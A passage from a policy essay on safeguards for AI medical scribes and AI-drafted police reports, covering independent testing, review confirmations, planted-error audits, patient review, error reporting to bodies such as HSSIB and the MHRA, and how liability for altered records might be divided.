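Doctors in Ontario can buy AI scribes that the province has not approved, as Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two physicians who use scribes, point out in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*. They consider independent verification the most important of the auditor's recommendations, because Supply Ontario had relied so heavily on suppliers' claims about themselves. Procurement rules can't stop a doctor from choosing a bad product, but published test results could at least inform the choice.

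A later Canadian programme suggests that choosing AI scribes more carefully need not delay their adoption much. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health, used vendor testing and live demonstrations to choose scribes for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians. More than 10,000 registered within two weeks, and the programme has since supported over 11.5 million patient encounters. About 90 per cent of clinicians rated the tools valuable. Participants at the institute's meeting generally thought that investing too little in health AI was riskier than adopting it more widely, provided that safeguards keep pace.

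That condition matters because the programme is so large. If only one encounter in a thousand left a serious error in the record, the programme would already have produced 11,500 such errors. In its summary, the institute calls the inaccuracies a manageable risk as long as buyers are disciplined and people review the notes, but the experiments on human review give reason to doubt that review is an effective safeguard.

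The Federation's memo proposes national testing for police tools, which would spare small departments from judging products themselves. About three quarters of America's 18,000 law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers. The Department of Justice would pay to develop a test method, apply it to each new product and major update, and publish the results. Testing every major update would be valuable but expensive, and the memo does not estimate the cost.

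### Making people confirm that they have checked

The Auditor General also wanted AI scribes to make users confirm that they had reviewed each note. Supply Ontario agreed in principle, but promised only to work with vendors on the "feasibility" of requiring this in future purchases. The auditor's office follows up on its recommendations after two and five years.

Axon's guide suggests that confirmation is technically feasible, since officers already have to type their names under an acknowledgement before using a draft. Agencies can also have the software insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, which officers must delete before submitting the report. Another setting requires officers to change between 10 and 40 per cent of the words.

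These settings are better at detecting officers who haven't read the draft than at improving how officers check it, because the squirrels stand out far more than a plausible false detail would. In the Carnegie Mellon experiments, experienced officers corrected prewritten reports that contained inventions, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when encountered. The officers had no training in editing AI text, so better preparation might help.

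The editing requirement could do harm, because it forces officers to alter drafts that are already accurate. Officers can also meet the target without correcting anything, since moving words around counts as a change.

Agencies can also switch safeguards off. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) covers a *Mother Jones* investigation that found departments had done so and many were not disclosing their use of AI. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and incidents with an arrest, but an agency can remove both restrictions. Newly created user roles can generate drafts from transcripts but can't view the footage unless an administrator allows it. An agency that doesn't change this setting could ask officers to vouch for a report without letting them replay the footage.

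The Federation suggests inserting the kinds of errors AI makes into drafts and recording how many of them officers correct. This would measure how well officers check reports, which a typed name can't do. The software would have to remove any planted error the officer missed, or the test could leave false information in a report. Departments could also compare a sample of finished reports with the video, as Boulder, Colorado, tried in a monthly audit. Both methods take staff time, and AI-assisted police reports may not save any. According to the memo, the most rigorous study so far found no time savings from them.

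### Showing the summary to the person it describes

The person a record describes often knows something that no other reviewer does. Rebecca Green knew she had never taken psychedelic mushrooms, and the woman in the Australian footage knew she had reported no threats. A clinic could send the draft note to the patient and allow a few days for objections, and the Home Office could do the same with an interview summary before deciding a claim. People could then use their existing right to correction, because they would know there was something to correct.

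Some of their objections would be about whether the source is true rather than whether the summary matches it. A patient may object to a doctor's accurate note about heavy drinking. Staff could correct the summary whenever it departs from the source, and otherwise record the objection beside it. This takes time, and some records need exceptions. For example, police can't show a suspect a draft that reveals where a witness lives.

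Relying on people to check their own records also favours those who are well, confident and fluent in the language. A patient may recognise an invented drug but not know that a missing test result matters. The deployer should therefore treat the patient's review as an additional check and not count silence as approval. Consent needs similar care because patients may have little real choice. One participant at the C.D. Howe meeting described a physician who had declined to see a patient who asked not to have a scribe.

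### Reporting errors to someone who can see the pattern

Reports can reveal rare faults only if enough of them reach the same place. The MHRA's "yellow card" system, through which people report problems with medicines and devices, received five reports about AI scribes in one 12-month period, according to Patient Safety Learning. They concerned incorrect information, patient consent and failures to save files. Experts had expected more, and blamed the low number on providers who didn't know about the system or were too busy to use it. Because the MHRA now treats ordinary summarising scribes as outside device law, staff may be even less sure where to report an error.

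A button in the scribe could remove much of the work of reporting errors. A doctor could click it to send the faulty sentence, its source passage and the model version to a national database, with personal details removed. Investigators would also need to know how many notes each product writes, because fifty reports about a scribe used for ten million notes might be less worrying than five about one used for a thousand.

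Developers should see these reports, but there is a good reason not to leave the analysis to them. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) argues that a company may have an interest in what police reports say about its other products. For example, Axon could benefit if its Draft One software played down the effects of its Taser, and the pattern would be hard to see in any single case. Stanley describes an incentive and does not prove that companies act on it, but an independent body could test whether they do.

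In England, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) may clarify who should do this work. On 6 August 2026 it announced an investigation into AI scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* sets out its plan to examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, what risks they pose, and how people understand accountability for their safety locally and nationally. HSSIB found that adoption was accelerating while attention had focused more on efficiency than safety. It also doubted that existing ways of reporting AI incidents were mature enough to reveal new risks.

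*AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, expects HSSIB's investigation to concentrate on scribes that are not medical devices. HSSIB's announcement does not set that limit, but it does restrict the work to acute hospital care for adults, so errors in GP surgeries may receive little attention. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027.

HSSIB investigates to improve safety and does not decide who is to blame or who should pay. That makes staff more willing to talk about mistakes, but injured patients can't expect compensation from an investigation. HSSIB's work on other software suggests what it may find. Its *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) warned that trusts were managing the risks of electronic prescribing systems whose design, purchase and regulation varied widely. James Titcombe of the charity Patient Safety Watch has passed on a warning that health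 care could lose its capacity for such system-wide investigations, and calls that prospect "a tragic setback for patient safety".

### Dividing responsibility by control

Each of these measures depends on a different party, which suggests dividing responsibility the same way. The law professor Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For altered records, the developer would answer for faults that recur across customers. The deployer would answer for its choice of product and for the time and evidence it gives staff to check. The signer would answer for errors that a reasonable check would have found.

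The NHS note that lost the word "null" shows how the division would work. Public accounts of the case omit most of the facts needed to apply the division, so the table lists what an investigator would have to establish.

| Party | It would be responsible if… | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The scribe had dropped negations before, or realistic tests would have shown that it did | Test results, model versions and reports from other customers |
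| Deployer | It bought the scribe without looking at its accuracy, ignored earlier errors or left too little time for checking | Purchase records, error reports and clinic schedules |
| Signer | The laboratory result was at hand and a reasonable doctor would have compared it with the note | The result, the first draft and the doctor's edits |

More than one row could apply. For example, a doctor might have skipped an easy check on a note from a scribe with a known fault. The doctor's carelessness should not excuse the developer, and the patient shouldn't have to work out how much each party owes. The deployer could compensate the patient first and then recover part of the money from the developer, which has the records to contest the claim and can insure against it.

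This arrangement still fails if the recording and first draft are missing, because nobody can then tell whether the speech recognition, the language model or the doctor removed the word. A court could presume against whichever party should have kept that evidence, much as the EU's new directive presumes a defect when a developer refuses to disclose evidence. That would help only if the law had already required someone to keep it.

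It also fails if everybody behaved reasonably. Suppose the scribe drops a negation once in 100,000 notes. A developer that tested it on 1,000 realistic consultations would have only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the fault. The surgery might have chosen the product carefully, and the doctor might have read the note properly and still missed one absent word. The patient would have spent weeks wrongly believing they had a serious disease, even though each party had done its work properly.

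English negligence law generally doesn't compensate such distress unless it amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. Data protection law can compensate it, but only if an organisation has broken that law. A no-fault scheme would avoid the argument about who was careless. New Zealand has one for injuries caused by medical treatment, but it covers mental harm only when a physical injury caused it. A patient who was only frightened by the false diagnosis would therefore receive nothing.
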